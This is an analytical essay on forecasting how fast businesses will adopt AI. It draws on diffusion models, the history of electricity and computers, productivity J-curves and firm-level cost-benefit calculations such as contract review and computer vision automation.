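Textbook values are p = 0.03 and q = 0.38. With these values, new adoption peaks after ln(q/p)/(p + q) = 2.54/0.41 = 6.2 years. Only 3.6% of eventual adopters start in the first year, but at the peak they start at a rate of 11% a year. The table shows the effect of changing one coefficient.

| p | q | Years to peak | Share adopted by the peak | Years to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
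| 0.03 | 0.38 | 6.2 | 46% | 11.8 |
| 0.01 | 0.38 | 9.3 | 49% | 15.0 |
| 0.03 | 0.19 | 8.4 | 42% | 19.1 |
| 0.03 | 0.76 | 4.1 | 48% | 6.9 |

Cutting p to a third delays the whole curve by about three years. Halving q delays the peak by only two years but the 90% mark by more than seven, because late adopters depend mostly on imitation.

Companies multiply F by m, the total number of eventual adopters, to turn these shares into sales. Doubling m doubles sales in every year but does not change the date of the peak. The timing of adoption therefore does not indicate the size of the market, so a company has to estimate it separately or infer it after growth has started to slow. A good fit also does not show that people imitate each other, even though the coefficient is named for imitation, because a threshold model could fit just as well.

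A new product has no sales history, so forecasters estimate how fast it will spread from the adoption of earlier products. In mid-2025, Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* did this using household technologies from electricity onwards. The trend implied that a product released in 2022 would take about 8 years to reach 10% of the population and 10.5 years to reach 30%. ChatGPT took just under two years to reach 10% of Americans as weekly users, and about six months more to reach 30%. The comparison favors ChatGPT because opening a free website takes less commitment than wiring a house, but it shows how much these forecasts depend on the choice of earlier products.

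### Fitting a curve to AI

When adoption is far below its ceiling, a logistic curve is almost exactly exponential, so early growth is nearly the same whatever the ceiling. For example, suppose two technologies both start at 1% adoption with a slope of 1 per year, but have ceilings of 40% and 80%. After two years they reach 6.4% and 6.8%, a difference most surveys could not detect. After eight years they reach 39% and 78%.

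A logistic curve slows after its halfway point, so slowing growth is the first real clue to where the ceiling is. But adoption can slow for other reasons. *New Data Reveals AI Adoption In Corporate Spaces Leveling Off* (Mousicos, 2025) reported in June that Ramp's index seemed to be flattening after ten months of growth. The index then rose, stopped again at 45% in November, and had passed 50% by March 2026. Anyone who took either pause as a sign that adoption was nearing its ceiling would have set the ceiling too low.

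A national curve also combines industries that may have different ceilings. According to FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), software and publishing firms have led Ramp's index since 2023, with finance close behind and hotels and restaurants last. David similarly points out that combining states that started planting new corn seed in different years gives a slower curve than most of them followed individually. Restaurants might follow a similar curve to software firms a few years later, or they might have a lower ceiling, like western Kansas, where much of the land would never suit the new seed.

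The logistic curve also treats the technology as fixed. Griliches (1998), in *Introduction to "R&D and Productivity"*, recalled being "not entirely happy" with a curve driven by the passage of time. In an appendix to his thesis, he had tried a model in which adoption depended on profitability, which rose as hybrid seed improved and its price fell. Treating the technology as fixed is a bigger problem for AI, because a business that tried a chatbot in 2023 and one that buys a coding agent in 2026 are adopting very different products.

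Rapid improvement can slow adoption for a time. In a model by Paul David and Trond Olsen, a firm should buy a machine once a year's benefit exceeds the interest on its price plus the amount the price will fall if the firm waits. If a $100,000 system will cost 30% less next year and interest is 5%, it has to bring in more than $35,000 a year to be worth buying now. A monthly chatbot subscription avoids this problem because the firm can cancel it, but a firm that spends heavily on connecting today's AI to its systems may have to redo the work.

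Forecasters also disagree about when the curve begins. Epoch AI starts from ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but acknowledges that one could start from GPT-3's release in 2020, or even from much earlier language models, which would mean that adoption takes decades. In a Bass model with textbook values, new adoption would peak in early 2029 if it began with ChatGPT and in the summer of 2026 if it began with GPT-3. Epoch AI rejects much earlier dates on the grounds that language models before about 2020 were far less useful. This is reasonable, but it means that choosing a start date requires judging when models became capable enough to count.

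A count of adopters is a poor measure of how much they use the technology. Griliches measured acreage, so his curves captured both how many farmers had started planting hybrids and how much of their land they had converted. Almost no farmer planted only hybrids in the first year. Ramp's index counts a firm as an adopter from its first payment, but in October 2026 the top 1% of firms spent a median of $10,200 per employee a month, about 600 times as much as the median firm.

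Some adopters also stop using AI. A JPMorganChase study of small businesses counts a firm as an adopter if it has ever paid for AI, so the adoption figure can never fall, and as a user only in periods when it pays. Quitting can greatly lower long-run use. In the textbook Bass model, if a tenth of current users quit each year and could later return, the share using the technology would settle at about 76% instead of 100%.

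### Ceilings that rise

Griliches wrote in 1960 that a ceiling is "not unique or constant", because better hybrids or a better market for corn would raise it, though a constant one fitted nearly all his areas well. One way to include such changes is to let the K in the logistic equation vary:

dP/dt = bP(1 − P/K(t))

Knudson (1991), in *Incorporating Technological Change in Diffusion Models*, tested a model of this kind on short-stemmed wheat varieties in the United States. The model allowed for a changing ceiling, improvements in the varieties and farmers giving them up. It fitted the data better than a logistic curve with a fixed ceiling.

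Suppose the ceiling rises steadily by c percentage points a year. Once adoption is close to the ceiling, it stays roughly c/b points below it, where b is the slope. With a slope of 1 and a ceiling that rises five points a year, the gap is about five points. Adoption then grows only as fast as the ceiling does, and faster imitation only narrows the gap. A long-run forecast of adoption therefore depends almost entirely on a forecast of what AI will be good enough to do.

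Researchers have proposed several ways to set a rising ceiling for AI adoption. *Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency* (Alpay and Alpay, 2025) defines the ceiling as the share of tasks on which AI brings a net benefit after accounting for errors, time and inconvenience. If a correct contract review saves $50, a wrong one costs $200, and checking costs $5 either way, AI is worth using only when it is right more than 82% of the time. A small gain in reliability could therefore make AI worth using for a large group of tasks at once.

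In *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)*, Barr (2026) gives each industry its own ceiling. Barr raises the ceiling as benchmark scores and METR's time horizon improve, and lowers it where regulation forbids some uses. Firms move towards their industry's ceiling in three successive logistic waves. The ceiling for investment banking is more than twice the one for construction. These figures depend partly on Barr's own scoring, and Barr presents the application to 14 companies as an illustration rather than a test.

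In Roman and Bertolotti's *Toward a new AI winter?* (2026), the ceiling for each technology rises as related technologies develop, so growth can resume after a plateau. When they add investment to the model, too much of it can produce booms and busts. In 1987, John Norton and Bass gave each generation of a product its own Bass curve. Each generation takes customers from the previous one and attracts some who would never have bought the earlier product. This seems a natural way to model AI, but new generations now arrive every few months, too quickly for anyone to estimate the previous one's curve.

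More flexible models also fit past data more easily, whether or not they are right. With a fixed ceiling, the pause at 45% would have led to a definite forecast that soon proved wrong. A forecaster with a movable ceiling could have explained the pause and the later growth equally well. To forecast adoption, such a model needs a rule for how much a given improvement in AI raises the ceiling, and nobody has yet tested such a rule against later adoption.

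### Epoch AI's forecast so far

Epoch AI's mid-2025 essay also includes a simple forecast that can now be checked. In Ramp's data, the share of American businesses paying for AI was then approaching 40%, and an S-curve fitted to the data reached about 80% by 2028. Epoch AI called the fit naive and warned that Ramp's customers might be unusually early adopters. Because those customers include many technology and finance firms, Epoch AI weighted each sector by its share of American businesses.

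*Business Spending Report Spring 2026* (Ramp, 2026) puts Ramp's published index at 50.4% in March 2026, and Kharazian gives 56.8% for October. A logistic curve that started from 40% in mid-2025, with a ceiling of 100%, would be at about 63% in October 2026 if it were to reach 80% at the start of 2028, and at about 56% if it were to reach 80% at the end of 2028. The October figure therefore matches the slower forecast.

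Two differences in measurement make Epoch AI's forecast look more accurate than it is. Technology and finance firms adopt more AI than others, so Epoch AI's weighting would probably lower the October figure. Ramp also changed its method in June 2026. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* reported that 32.3% of businesses paid OpenAI in April. The next release, *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?*, put the figure at 39.5%, although Ramp described OpenAI's share as flat. The method change must also account for some of the rise in the overall index from 50.6% in April. Adoption has probably been somewhat slower than Epoch AI's curve implied, but it has not stalled.

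The ceiling on adoption is still uncertain. Logistic curves with ceilings of 100% and 65% fit the figures of 40% in mid-2025 and 56.8% in October 2026 equally well, if those figures are taken at face value. The first curve reaches about 80% at the end of 2028, and the second reaches 64%. In autumn 2026 the first would gain about 1.1 percentage points a month and the second about 0.7. Ramp's index rose by 0.66 points in September and by 1 point in October.

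## What electricity and computers show about delay

The economic gain from a technology can come decades after people start using it, so even an accurate adoption curve does not show when to expect it. American factories installed their first electric motors in the 1880s, and by 1919 motors supplied more than half of the power that drove their machines. Output per hour of factory work rose by 12% in the ten years before 1919 and by 72% in the ten years after. In 1990, when computers seemed to be doing little for productivity, Paul David suggested in "The Dynamo and the Computer" that they might raise it once businesses had reorganised around them, as the dynamo (an electric generator) had. People who expect AI to change the economy slowly often compare it to electricity in the same way.

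### From steam engines to unit drive

A typical nineteenth-century factory ran on one large steam engine or water wheel, which turned iron shafts hung from the ceiling along the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, describes the drawbacks. All the shafts turned all day, even if only a few machines were working, and turning them took between a third and three quarters of the engine's power. A broken shaft could stop a whole room. The machines had to stand in rows beneath the shafts, regardless of the order of the work.

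Factory owners first used electricity to replace the engine and kept everything else. In the 1890s, one motor in the basement of a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, drove 1,200 looms through shafts and belts. This let the mill use power from a dam upriver, but the factory floor worked as before. For large factories without cheap water power nearby, steam was often still cheaper.

Some factories then moved to *group drive*, in which each motor turned a short shaft for one group of machines, so a workshop could shut down while the rest of the factory kept running. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%. But energy made up only about 0.5 to 3% of the cost of production, so even a 25% cut saved less than 1% of total cost.

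*Unit drive* put a separate motor on each machine and did away with the shafts. It was an unimpressive way to save power, because each motor had to be big enough for its own machine's heaviest load, so a factory often needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as with group drive. The main gain came from removing the shafts, which let owners arrange machines in the order of the work, run cranes overhead, put lights where the belts had been, and extend a building without stopping production. F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, told engineers in 1901 that factories often got 20 or 30% more output from the same floor space, machines and workers. He was summarising reports from early enthusiasts, so the typical gain may have been smaller, but it was many times what a factory could save on coal.

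### Why the gain came in the 1920s

Devine gives the following figures for American manufacturing. The two productivity columns are indexes, with 1879 as 100.

| Year | Electric share of power for machinery | Output per hour of work | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

From 1909 to 1929 the electric share rose roughly along a logistic curve with a slope of 0.12 a year. At that slope, going from 12% to 88% takes about 34 years. The electric share rose by 28 points in the 1910s and 25 points in the 1920s, but output per hour grew by 1.1% a year in the first decade and 5.6% a year in the second.

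The most likely explanation is that factories were mostly replacing engines in the first decade and redesigning production in the second. Nobody collected statistics on unit drive, so Devine uses engineers' debates, textbooks and the design of machine tools to date its spread. In 1904, several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30% of their models for it. An engineer at General Electric still recommended group drive for many uses in 1926, and one shoe factory in Maine ran its old shafts from an electric motor until 1962.

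David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute the slow start largely to old factories that still worked. Owners had little reason to scrap a sound building full of shafts and belts, so unit drive mostly had to wait for new factories. These were often single-storey buildings in which materials could move straight from one machine to the next. Companies built many of them in the 1920s, when investment was high.

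The power supply also caused some of the delay. In 1909, factories generated 64% of the electricity that ran their motors. Large companies therefore did not have to wait for a power grid, but small ones often could not afford a generator. Regional utilities cut their prices sharply in real terms from about 1914, and David and Wright believe that electrification gained momentum only then.

The surge had other causes besides electricity. War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and by the 1920s industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher, relative to prices, than ten years earlier. Employers became choosier about whom they hired and kept workers longer. Ford had also shown other manufacturers how to run an assembly line. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups, which suggests a common cause, but electricity and higher wages could each be one.

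Britain's national grid came late, mostly between 1929 and 1933, but by the end of the 1930s its factories were about as electrified as American ones. British manufacturers could copy methods that Americans had taken decades to work out. Even so, their total factor productivity (output relative to labour and capital combined) grew by only 1.9% a year from 1924 to 1937, compared with more than 5% in American manufacturing in the 1920s. Similar levels of adoption had very different economic effects, and David and Wright suspect that differences in management and schooling mattered.

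### Computers and the productivity paradox

The economist Robert Solow wrote in 1987 that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) reports that American output per hour grew by about 3.1% a year from 1950 to 1972, 1.3% from 1972 to 1988, and 0.8% from 1988 to 1996. Businesses bought more and more computers during the last two periods.

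David thought that businesses had used computers much as the Taftville mill used its motor. In the 1970s, offices could buy single-purpose machines, such as word processors for contracts and purchase orders. The personal computer displaced these in the mid-1980s because it was more flexible. Staff could produce better-looking reports, but companies hardly changed how they divided up the work. Many personal computers served mainly as expensive terminals for the company's mainframe. Writing even a letter now involved templates, file servers, backups and calls for technical help, and few firms tracked what this cost them.

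One rival explanation was that the statistics missed real gains, such as being able to book a flight at any hour, and David accepted that this was partly true. Another was that computers were overrated, or too small a part of the economy to matter much. The economist Daniel Sichel calculated that hardware and software together added only about a quarter of a percentage point to annual growth between 1987 and 1993. If that is right, the lack of a visible boom can be explained without reorganisation, but the fall in productivity growth so far below its earlier rate remains unexplained.

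The timing only weakly supports the comparison between computers and electricity. Computers provided 0.56% of the services of business equipment in 1979, 4.9% in 1985 and 13.8% in 1990. Electric motors had reached about 5% of factory power in 1899, twenty years before the productivity surge began. On the same schedule, the computer surge would have begun in 2005, twenty years after 1985, but growth in output per hour had already quickened by about 1997. The two percentages measure different things, so matching them was never a good way to predict a date, and David and Wright had warned against it. They thought the history of electricity showed only that it was too early to be disappointed in computers, not that a surge would come or when.

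### The productivity J-curve

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, attribute the delay to both slow reorganisation and faulty measurement. A general-purpose technology needs complementary investment in skills, data, software and reorganisation to be profitable, and national accounts record much of this investment badly. Statisticians count a machine that a company buys as output and add it to the capital stock, but when the company spends the same amount on developing a better procedure, they usually count the cost and not the procedure.

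Suppose a company has 100 workers, each of whom makes one unit of goods a year. For two years, the company moves ten of them from production to redesigning the work around a new technology. In the third year they return to production, and the new methods raise output to 106 units.

| Year | Goods made | Value of redesign work | Measured output per worker | Output per worker with redesign counted |
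|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 106 | 0 | 1.06 | 1.06 |

Measured productivity falls by 10% in the first year because some of what the workers produce isn't counted, although they are as productive as before. It then jumps by 18% in the third year, when the true rise is 6%. Plotted over time, measured productivity dips and then climbs above its starting point, in the shape of a J. Part of the 6% is a return on the 20 units of work invested earlier, so total factor productivity rose by less than 6%, or perhaps not at all.

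The curve is much smoother for a whole economy because companies start at different times and keep investing. Measured growth is too low while uncounted investment is growing quickly, and too high later, when companies invest less and benefit from what they have built. Applying the method to American data in 2018, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that total factor productivity was 11.3% above its official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017, which means official statistics understated annual growth by about 0.3 percentage points over that period. Most of the effect came from software. If the estimate is right, companies were still building uncounted assets around software decades after they began using it.

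The same 2018 working paper found that AI investment had a small but growing effect on measured productivity. That was four years before ChatGPT, so the result has little bearing on how large the effect is now.

The J-curve plausibly explains why early productivity figures disappoint, but it also makes those figures hard to use in a forecast. If a company spends two years reorganising around a new technology, its productivity figures won't show whether the technology is useful until the third year. David made a similar point about whole economies, which can put a lot of money into what he called "blind alleys". To tell useful technologies from useless ones early, a forecaster needs evidence from outside the productivity statistics, such as whether the first companies to reorganise have begun to outperform the rest.

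### Adoption lags in many technologies

Electricity and computers are famous partly because their benefits came late, so they may not be typical. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) studied 15 technologies, from steamships and railways to the internet, in 166 countries over two centuries. They found that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention.

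Few countries recorded when they first used the telegraph or the truck, so Comin and Hobijn inferred the date from the shape of later growth. In their model, a technology is a series of improved versions. The first few versions to reach a country add a lot to what producers there can do, and later ones add less, so growth in use slows with time since arrival. Apart from the effect of national income, the equation is roughly

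ln(use) = A + B × t + C × ln(t − T)

where t is the year, T is the year the technology effectively arrived, and A, B and C are constants. A differs from country to country, so heavy use does not by itself imply early arrival. The last term adds about C/5 to annual growth five years after arrival but only C/50 after fifty years. If growth in use is slowing quickly, the technology arrived recently, and if it has been steady for a long time, the technology arrived long ago. The adoption lag is T minus the year of invention.

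For steam and motor ships, the method gives arrival dates of 1813 for the United States, 1868 for Argentina, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria. But in Comin and Hobijn's 2008 draft, the method gave unusable results for about a third of the 1,278 combinations of country and technology, mostly because the results implied that a country had adopted a technology more than ten years before its invention.

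In the draft, the average lag fell by 4.3 years for each decade newer a technology was, and the trend was nearly the same before and after 1950. Steamships and railways took about a century to reach half of the countries in the sample, while personal computers and the internet took less than 15 years.

*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, extended the work to 31 technologies for the World Intellectual Property Organization. The average lag was 41 years; electricity had a lag of 49 years, personal computers 14, the internet 6 and 4G mobile networks 2. Some of these figures make recent technologies appear to spread faster than they do. The 4G data record how many people live within reach of a network, which measures deployment rather than adoption. The data also cannot yet include a technology invented in 2009 that will take forty years to reach most countries, so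 the newest technologies in the sample are bound to have short lags. The absence of such slow-spreading technologies does not explain the decline in lags among nineteenth-century inventions, which have had plenty of time to spread.

Some recent technologies have also been slow. Fink and colleagues estimate a lag of 56 years for solar power, counted from the silicon cell of 1954, and 37 years for electric cars, counted from a General Motors prototype of 1973. Electric cars were on the road before 1900, and counting from then would make their lag more than a century. Estimates for AI depend just as much on the starting date.

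A 45-year average adoption lag is a poor guide to how soon American offices will use AI. The average covers poor countries as well as rich ones, and the United States and Britain adopted most technologies much sooner than others. It also measures only the time until a technology arrives in a country, and wide use takes longer. For technologies invented before 1990, developing countries steadily narrowed the gap with rich ones in adoption lags, but the gap in intensity of use grew.

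### Is AI like electricity?

Unlike electricity, AI needs no new wiring in the places that use it. A factory owner had to install motors and buy or generate power, but a law firm already has computers and an internet connection. ChatGPT's rapid spread shows how much time this saves. Having the infrastructure in place removes one cause of the delay seen with electricity, but probably not the main one. Electric motors already supplied half of factory power before productivity rose sharply, and personal computers ran from ordinary wall sockets but still took years to raise measured productivity.

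Reorganisation is therefore the stronger part of the analogy. Law firms designed their billing and training for work without AI, much as factories were laid out around overhead drive shafts. These arrangements should be easier to replace than a factory because changing them doesn't require a new building, and a new firm can start without them. If AI follows the pattern of unit drive, the largest early gains will be in new firms, and statistics on existing firms will miss them.

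Some technologies have needed very little reorganisation. Devine notes that factories kept their shafts and belts when they switched from water to steam earlier in the nineteenth century, and that most of the benefit came from cheaper or more dependable power and a freer choice of location. Uses of AI probably also differ in how much reorganisation they need. A tool that summarises documents fits into the existing working day, whereas one that negotiates a contract changes the lawyers' role.

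The analogy is weakest on costs. Replacing the steam engine saved little because power was a small part of the cost of production. AI replaces labour, which is usually a large part. If labour makes up 60% of a firm's costs and AI could take over a quarter of it with no other change, the firm would save 15% before paying for the AI. That is twenty times the most a factory could expect to save by using 25% less coal. A firm in that position would not need to reorganise to profit from AI. But the calculation assumes that AI has the capability to do the work reliably enough to fit into existing routines, which we can't judge from the history of electricity.

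AI may also do some of the reorganising itself, whereas an electric motor could not redesign a factory. This may save less work than expected, since personal computers were also supposed to reduce office work but created a good deal of new work. Still, a forecaster who expects AI to become much more capable has reason to expect shorter delays than there were with electricity.

Larger samples of past technologies cannot settle the matter, because they leave out failures. Fink and colleagues deliberately chose major technologies that both rich and poor countries had widely adopted. Their data can show how long successful technologies took to arrive, but not how many promising ones never spread, so forecasters cannot use them to estimate the odds that a technology with disappointing early results will eventually succeed. The data also include no technology that could do much of the work of its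 own adoption.

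## When a firm finds AI worth using

AI is worth using when it saves a firm more on each job than it costs to run and check, and when the firm has enough of those jobs to recover what it spent on setting the system up. Similarly, a nineteenth-century farmer needed a certain number of acres before a reaper paid for itself. Whether AI meets these conditions depends on the task, so a law firm may sensibly use it for contracts and not for court filings.

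### The adoption decision

Suppose the AI will do a job N times before the firm replaces it. Using it pays if

L − r − c − e > F / N

Here L is the job's current labour cost, r is the cost of running the AI once, and c is the cost of having a person check the result. The expected cost of errors, e, is the extra chance of a mistake multiplied by the cost of a mistake. F is the fixed cost of integration, which includes connecting the AI to the firm's software, testing it and training staff. Dividing F by the left-hand side gives the number of jobs at which the firm breaks even.

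Contract review again serves as an example, here with invented figures. A lawyer who costs the firm $75 an hour takes two hours to review a contract, which costs $150. The AI costs $1 a contract to run, and a lawyer spends 40 minutes checking its work, which costs $50. The AI also misses one additional important clause per hundred contracts compared with a lawyer. Each such miss costs $3,000, which averages $30 a contract. The firm therefore saves $69 a contract before counting integration, which costs $60,000 for a system that lasts three years.

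A large firm that reviews 5,000 contracts a year spends $4 a contract on integration and gains $65 on each. A small firm that reviews 200 a year spends $100 a contract on integration and loses $31 on each. A firm breaks even at 290 contracts a year.

| Change | Contracts a year needed to break even |
|---|---|
| None | 290 |
| AI costs nothing to run | 286 |
| Half as many extra errors | 238 |
| Checking takes 20 minutes instead of 40 | 213 |
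| Checking takes 80 minutes instead of 40 | 1,053 |
| Integration costs $6,000 instead of $60,000 | 29 |

Of these changes, only cheaper integration would make AI worth using for the small firm. If checking took 100 minutes, using AI would lose money on every contract, however many a firm handled.

### A study of computer vision

Researchers studying AI and jobs had mostly counted the tasks AI might be able to do, which they called "exposed", without working out whether any firm would profit from using AI for them. Svanberg, Li and colleagues (January 2024) made that calculation for computer vision (AI that interprets images) in *Beyond AI Exposure*.

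Researchers searched nearly 20,000 task descriptions in a US Labor Department database and picked out 420 that a vision system might do, such as checking that trays contain the right items. They asked people who knew each task how accurate a worker has to be and what it would cost to collect more examples. They used the answers to estimate the cost of training an existing vision model to the same accuracy. Because the AI and the worker would then make equally many mistakes, the firm only has to compare five years of pay with five years of costs for the system.

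The largest cost was usually engineering, at $1,765,000 to build a system and $242,840 a year to maintain it. A bakery with five bakers on $48,000 each, who spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients, could save only about $14,000 a year. On these figures, a bakery would need about 220 bakers to cover the engineering cost alone.

Vision tasks made up 1.6% of pay in American businesses outside farming, and firms could profitably automate 23% of that. The share worth automating depends heavily on cost and scale. Even a firm with 5,000 employees, larger than 99.9% of American firms, could profitably automate less than a tenth of its vision work.

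| Assumption | Share of exposed pay worth automating |
|---|---|
| Best estimate | 23% |
| AI is worth twice as much as the worker it replaces | 30% |
| Data and computing are free, and a small team builds the system for $165,000 | 49% |
| One system does each task for the whole economy | 88% |

The system cost that a task could justify ranged from less than $1,000 to more than $100 million. Because this range is so wide, costs must fall by a large factor before each additional share of work becomes worth automating. Svanberg and colleagues calculated that if costs halved every year, tasks accounting for half of the exposed pay would be worth automating by 2026. If costs fell by 10% a year, the share would still be below half in 2042.

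AI adoption would in principle be faster if many firms shared one system, but a system that finds broken bones in X-rays may not find tumours in ultrasound scans, and a seller has to win customers one at a time. In a simulation where the scale of shared systems grew by 5% a year, they took decades to reach their full potential.

The engineering costs are a weak point because they come from a single case study of a time-series prediction project, a different problem from recognising images. The cost of accuracy is also uncertain. In the formula that Svanberg and colleagues used, halving the error rate takes about 320 times as much training data, but the formula is based on systems with at most 95% accuracy, and about 40% of the tasks required higher accuracy.

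The study also considered only AI that replaces the worker on a task completely. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by much of the same team, lets the firm choose how accurate to make the AI and leave the rest of the work to people. The firm improves the AI until another dollar spent on accuracy saves less than a dollar of labour. Because the last few points of accuracy cost the most, the cheapest choice is often to stop before them. Li and colleagues found that individual firms could profitably automate about 11% of exposed vision work, measured by pay, mostly by automating parts of tasks. They used new surveys and cost experiments, so the drop from 23% to 11% is not a trend.

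Li and colleagues expect many tasks to be only partly automated in the long run. This is convincing if each firm has to pay for its own system's accuracy. When they assumed that all firms could use the same system, the share of work worth automating rose sharply, and the systems did most of each task.

### General models and falling prices

A general model resembles the shared system in that calculation in some ways. Its developer pays for training once, and a law firm can use it with written instructions and a few documents, whereas a vision system in 2024 needed thousands of labelled pictures. Svanberg and colleagues already expected language to be easier than vision in this respect, though they thought specialised knowledge would still require extra training.

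Firms also no longer need to buy their own computers. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us* describes research on how cloud computing turns that fixed cost into a running cost. But a bank that wants a chatbot still has to pay to adapt a model to its private data. If few customers use the chatbot, the bank may not recover that cost, even though the AI answers each question more cheaply than a person. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, a summary of the vision study by some of its authors, calls such adaptation "last mile" customisation.

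Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of running AI well enough to reach a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question, but less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents.

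The price of achieving a given benchmark score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, by 66% a quarter, and about half as fast two years later. The rate also depends on the benchmark, and earlier estimates cited in *The Price of Progress* (2025) range from about a threefold to a thousandfold drop per year. Nils Lehr, commenting on Roodman and Bye's essay, objected that investors are covering AI companies' losses, so part of the decline may come from subsidies.

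In the contract example, a 13-fold fall in price would cut the running cost from $1 to 8 cents but hardly change the break-even volume. Price matters more for long tasks that need the best model. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) states that Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models, already costs too much to justify using it for many tasks. If prices keep falling, models with the same ability will be cheap enough for many of those tasks within a year or two.

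Cheap AI can also reduce the larger costs indirectly. At 8 cents a review, the firm could have the AI read each contract ten times and send a lawyer only the clauses where the readings differ. This would save checking time if the AI's mistakes vary from one reading to the next, but it would miss any mistake the AI makes every time.

Brookings argues that developers could reach almost any level of performance if they spent enough, so a gain in capability can equally be described as a fall in its price. Demand-side forecasters could therefore use the price decline as an input, but they would need the price of finished work, including the cost of failed attempts and human checks. That price has probably fallen much more slowly than the price of reaching a given benchmark score.

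### Speed limits

Narayanan and Kapoor's April 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" is probably the best-known argument that such costs will slow AI's effects. They expect transformative economic effects to take decades, because something different slows each of the four stages they describe. New methods come slowly where researchers would have to experiment on people, as with drugs or economic policy. Products improve slowly where developers discover failures only in use, as with self-driving cars. Users take time to change their habits, and organisations and laws take longer still. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a detailed reading of the essay, contrasts this slow progress with AlphaZero, which surpassed every human chess player after three hours of playing against itself.

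Narayanan and Kapoor's main example of poor reliability is a tool from Epic, a company that sells record-keeping software to hospitals. The tool was meant to warn doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in Epic's internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors an overwhelming number of false alarms. Missed cases raise e, and false alarms raise c because a doctor has to look into each one. The tool was a narrow statistical predictor, so its failure is weak evidence about today's general models. The failure is stronger evidence that buyers should not rely on a seller's own accuracy figures.

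Much of what an organisation's staff know is tacit, meaning nobody has written it down. A lawyer may know, for example, which clauses a long-standing client always accepts. Samples of past work do not always convey such knowledge. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.1 many of Epoch AI's graphics and asked it for a new one. Its chart was cluttered, whereas a staff designer given the same task produced a clean, simple one.

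Some knowledge is recorded but kept private. Svanberg and colleagues describe a manufacturer that wanted AI to identify its parts from customers' photos of broken ones. They doubted that the developer of a general model would have enough pictures of one company's products. This matters less if the manufacturer can give the model its catalogue along with the question. A firm that will not send data to an outside company can run an open model on its own machines. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best models that fit on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier.

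Liability determines who pays for errors. If a law firm's AI misses a clause, the client will probably seek compensation from the law firm, whatever the software company advertised. A seller that agreed to cover such losses would lower the firm's e without improving the AI, but would charge for taking on the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect firms to hold back because they fear a public backlash.

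Regulation can forbid a use. For example, rules against unlicensed legal practice may bar AI from advising people sued over debts. Regulation can also require a person to approve each decision, which sets a minimum for c. If a rule required a lawyer to spend 80 minutes on every contract, the break-even volume in the example would more than triple, even if the AI made no more mistakes.

Firms are also slow to buy. Svanberg and colleagues cite a sales blogger's figure that sellers of business software close as few as one deal in five. This evidence is thin, but some inertia appears even on OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers switch models with little effort. MIT FutureTech reports that older models there often keep their users after newer ones arrive, perhaps because testing a replacement takes work. AI companies have begun to do some of this work themselves. AI as Normal Technology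 describes OpenAI engineers working with the tractor maker John Deere, and directly with farmers, on personalised advice about applying pesticide.

Changes that many parties must make together are the hardest to predict. Narayanan and Kapoor's example is air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology although the cost of not modernising is enormous. A single airline can't fix this by investing more. Similarly, a law firm gains little from AI that can negotiate with another AI until the other side's lawyers also have such a system.

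### AI as a remote worker

Many of these obstacles arise when the firm has to adapt to the AI. A sufficiently capable AI might adapt to the firm instead, as a new employee does. A new lawyer working from home, for example, gets a login, uses the firm's existing document system, reads old files and asks colleagues questions. If an AI could learn the job in the same way, it would pick up the tacit knowledge and do most of the integration itself.

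If this took 40 hours of a lawyer's time, at a cost of $3,000, a firm would break even after 44 contracts, which the small firm reviews in less than three months. Unlike an employee, the AI could also be copied. Second Thoughts cites a proposal by the writer Dwarkesh Patel that a company could make a million copies of an AI engineer with all its skills, judgment and tacit knowledge. A firm would then need to train only one copy for any volume of work.

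*AI is Not Normal Technology* argues on similar grounds that electricity is the wrong comparison for AI, because earlier technologies assisted human thinking while AI does the thinking itself. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that the systems that recommend social media posts still need about a million lines of code around the AI model. The essay replies that AI now writes much of this kind of code, including about 90% of the code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

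AI can already operate ordinary office software. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a model that fills in online forms and updates customer records. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, the model scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. A firm could use such a model with old software that has no AI integration, which would remove part of F.

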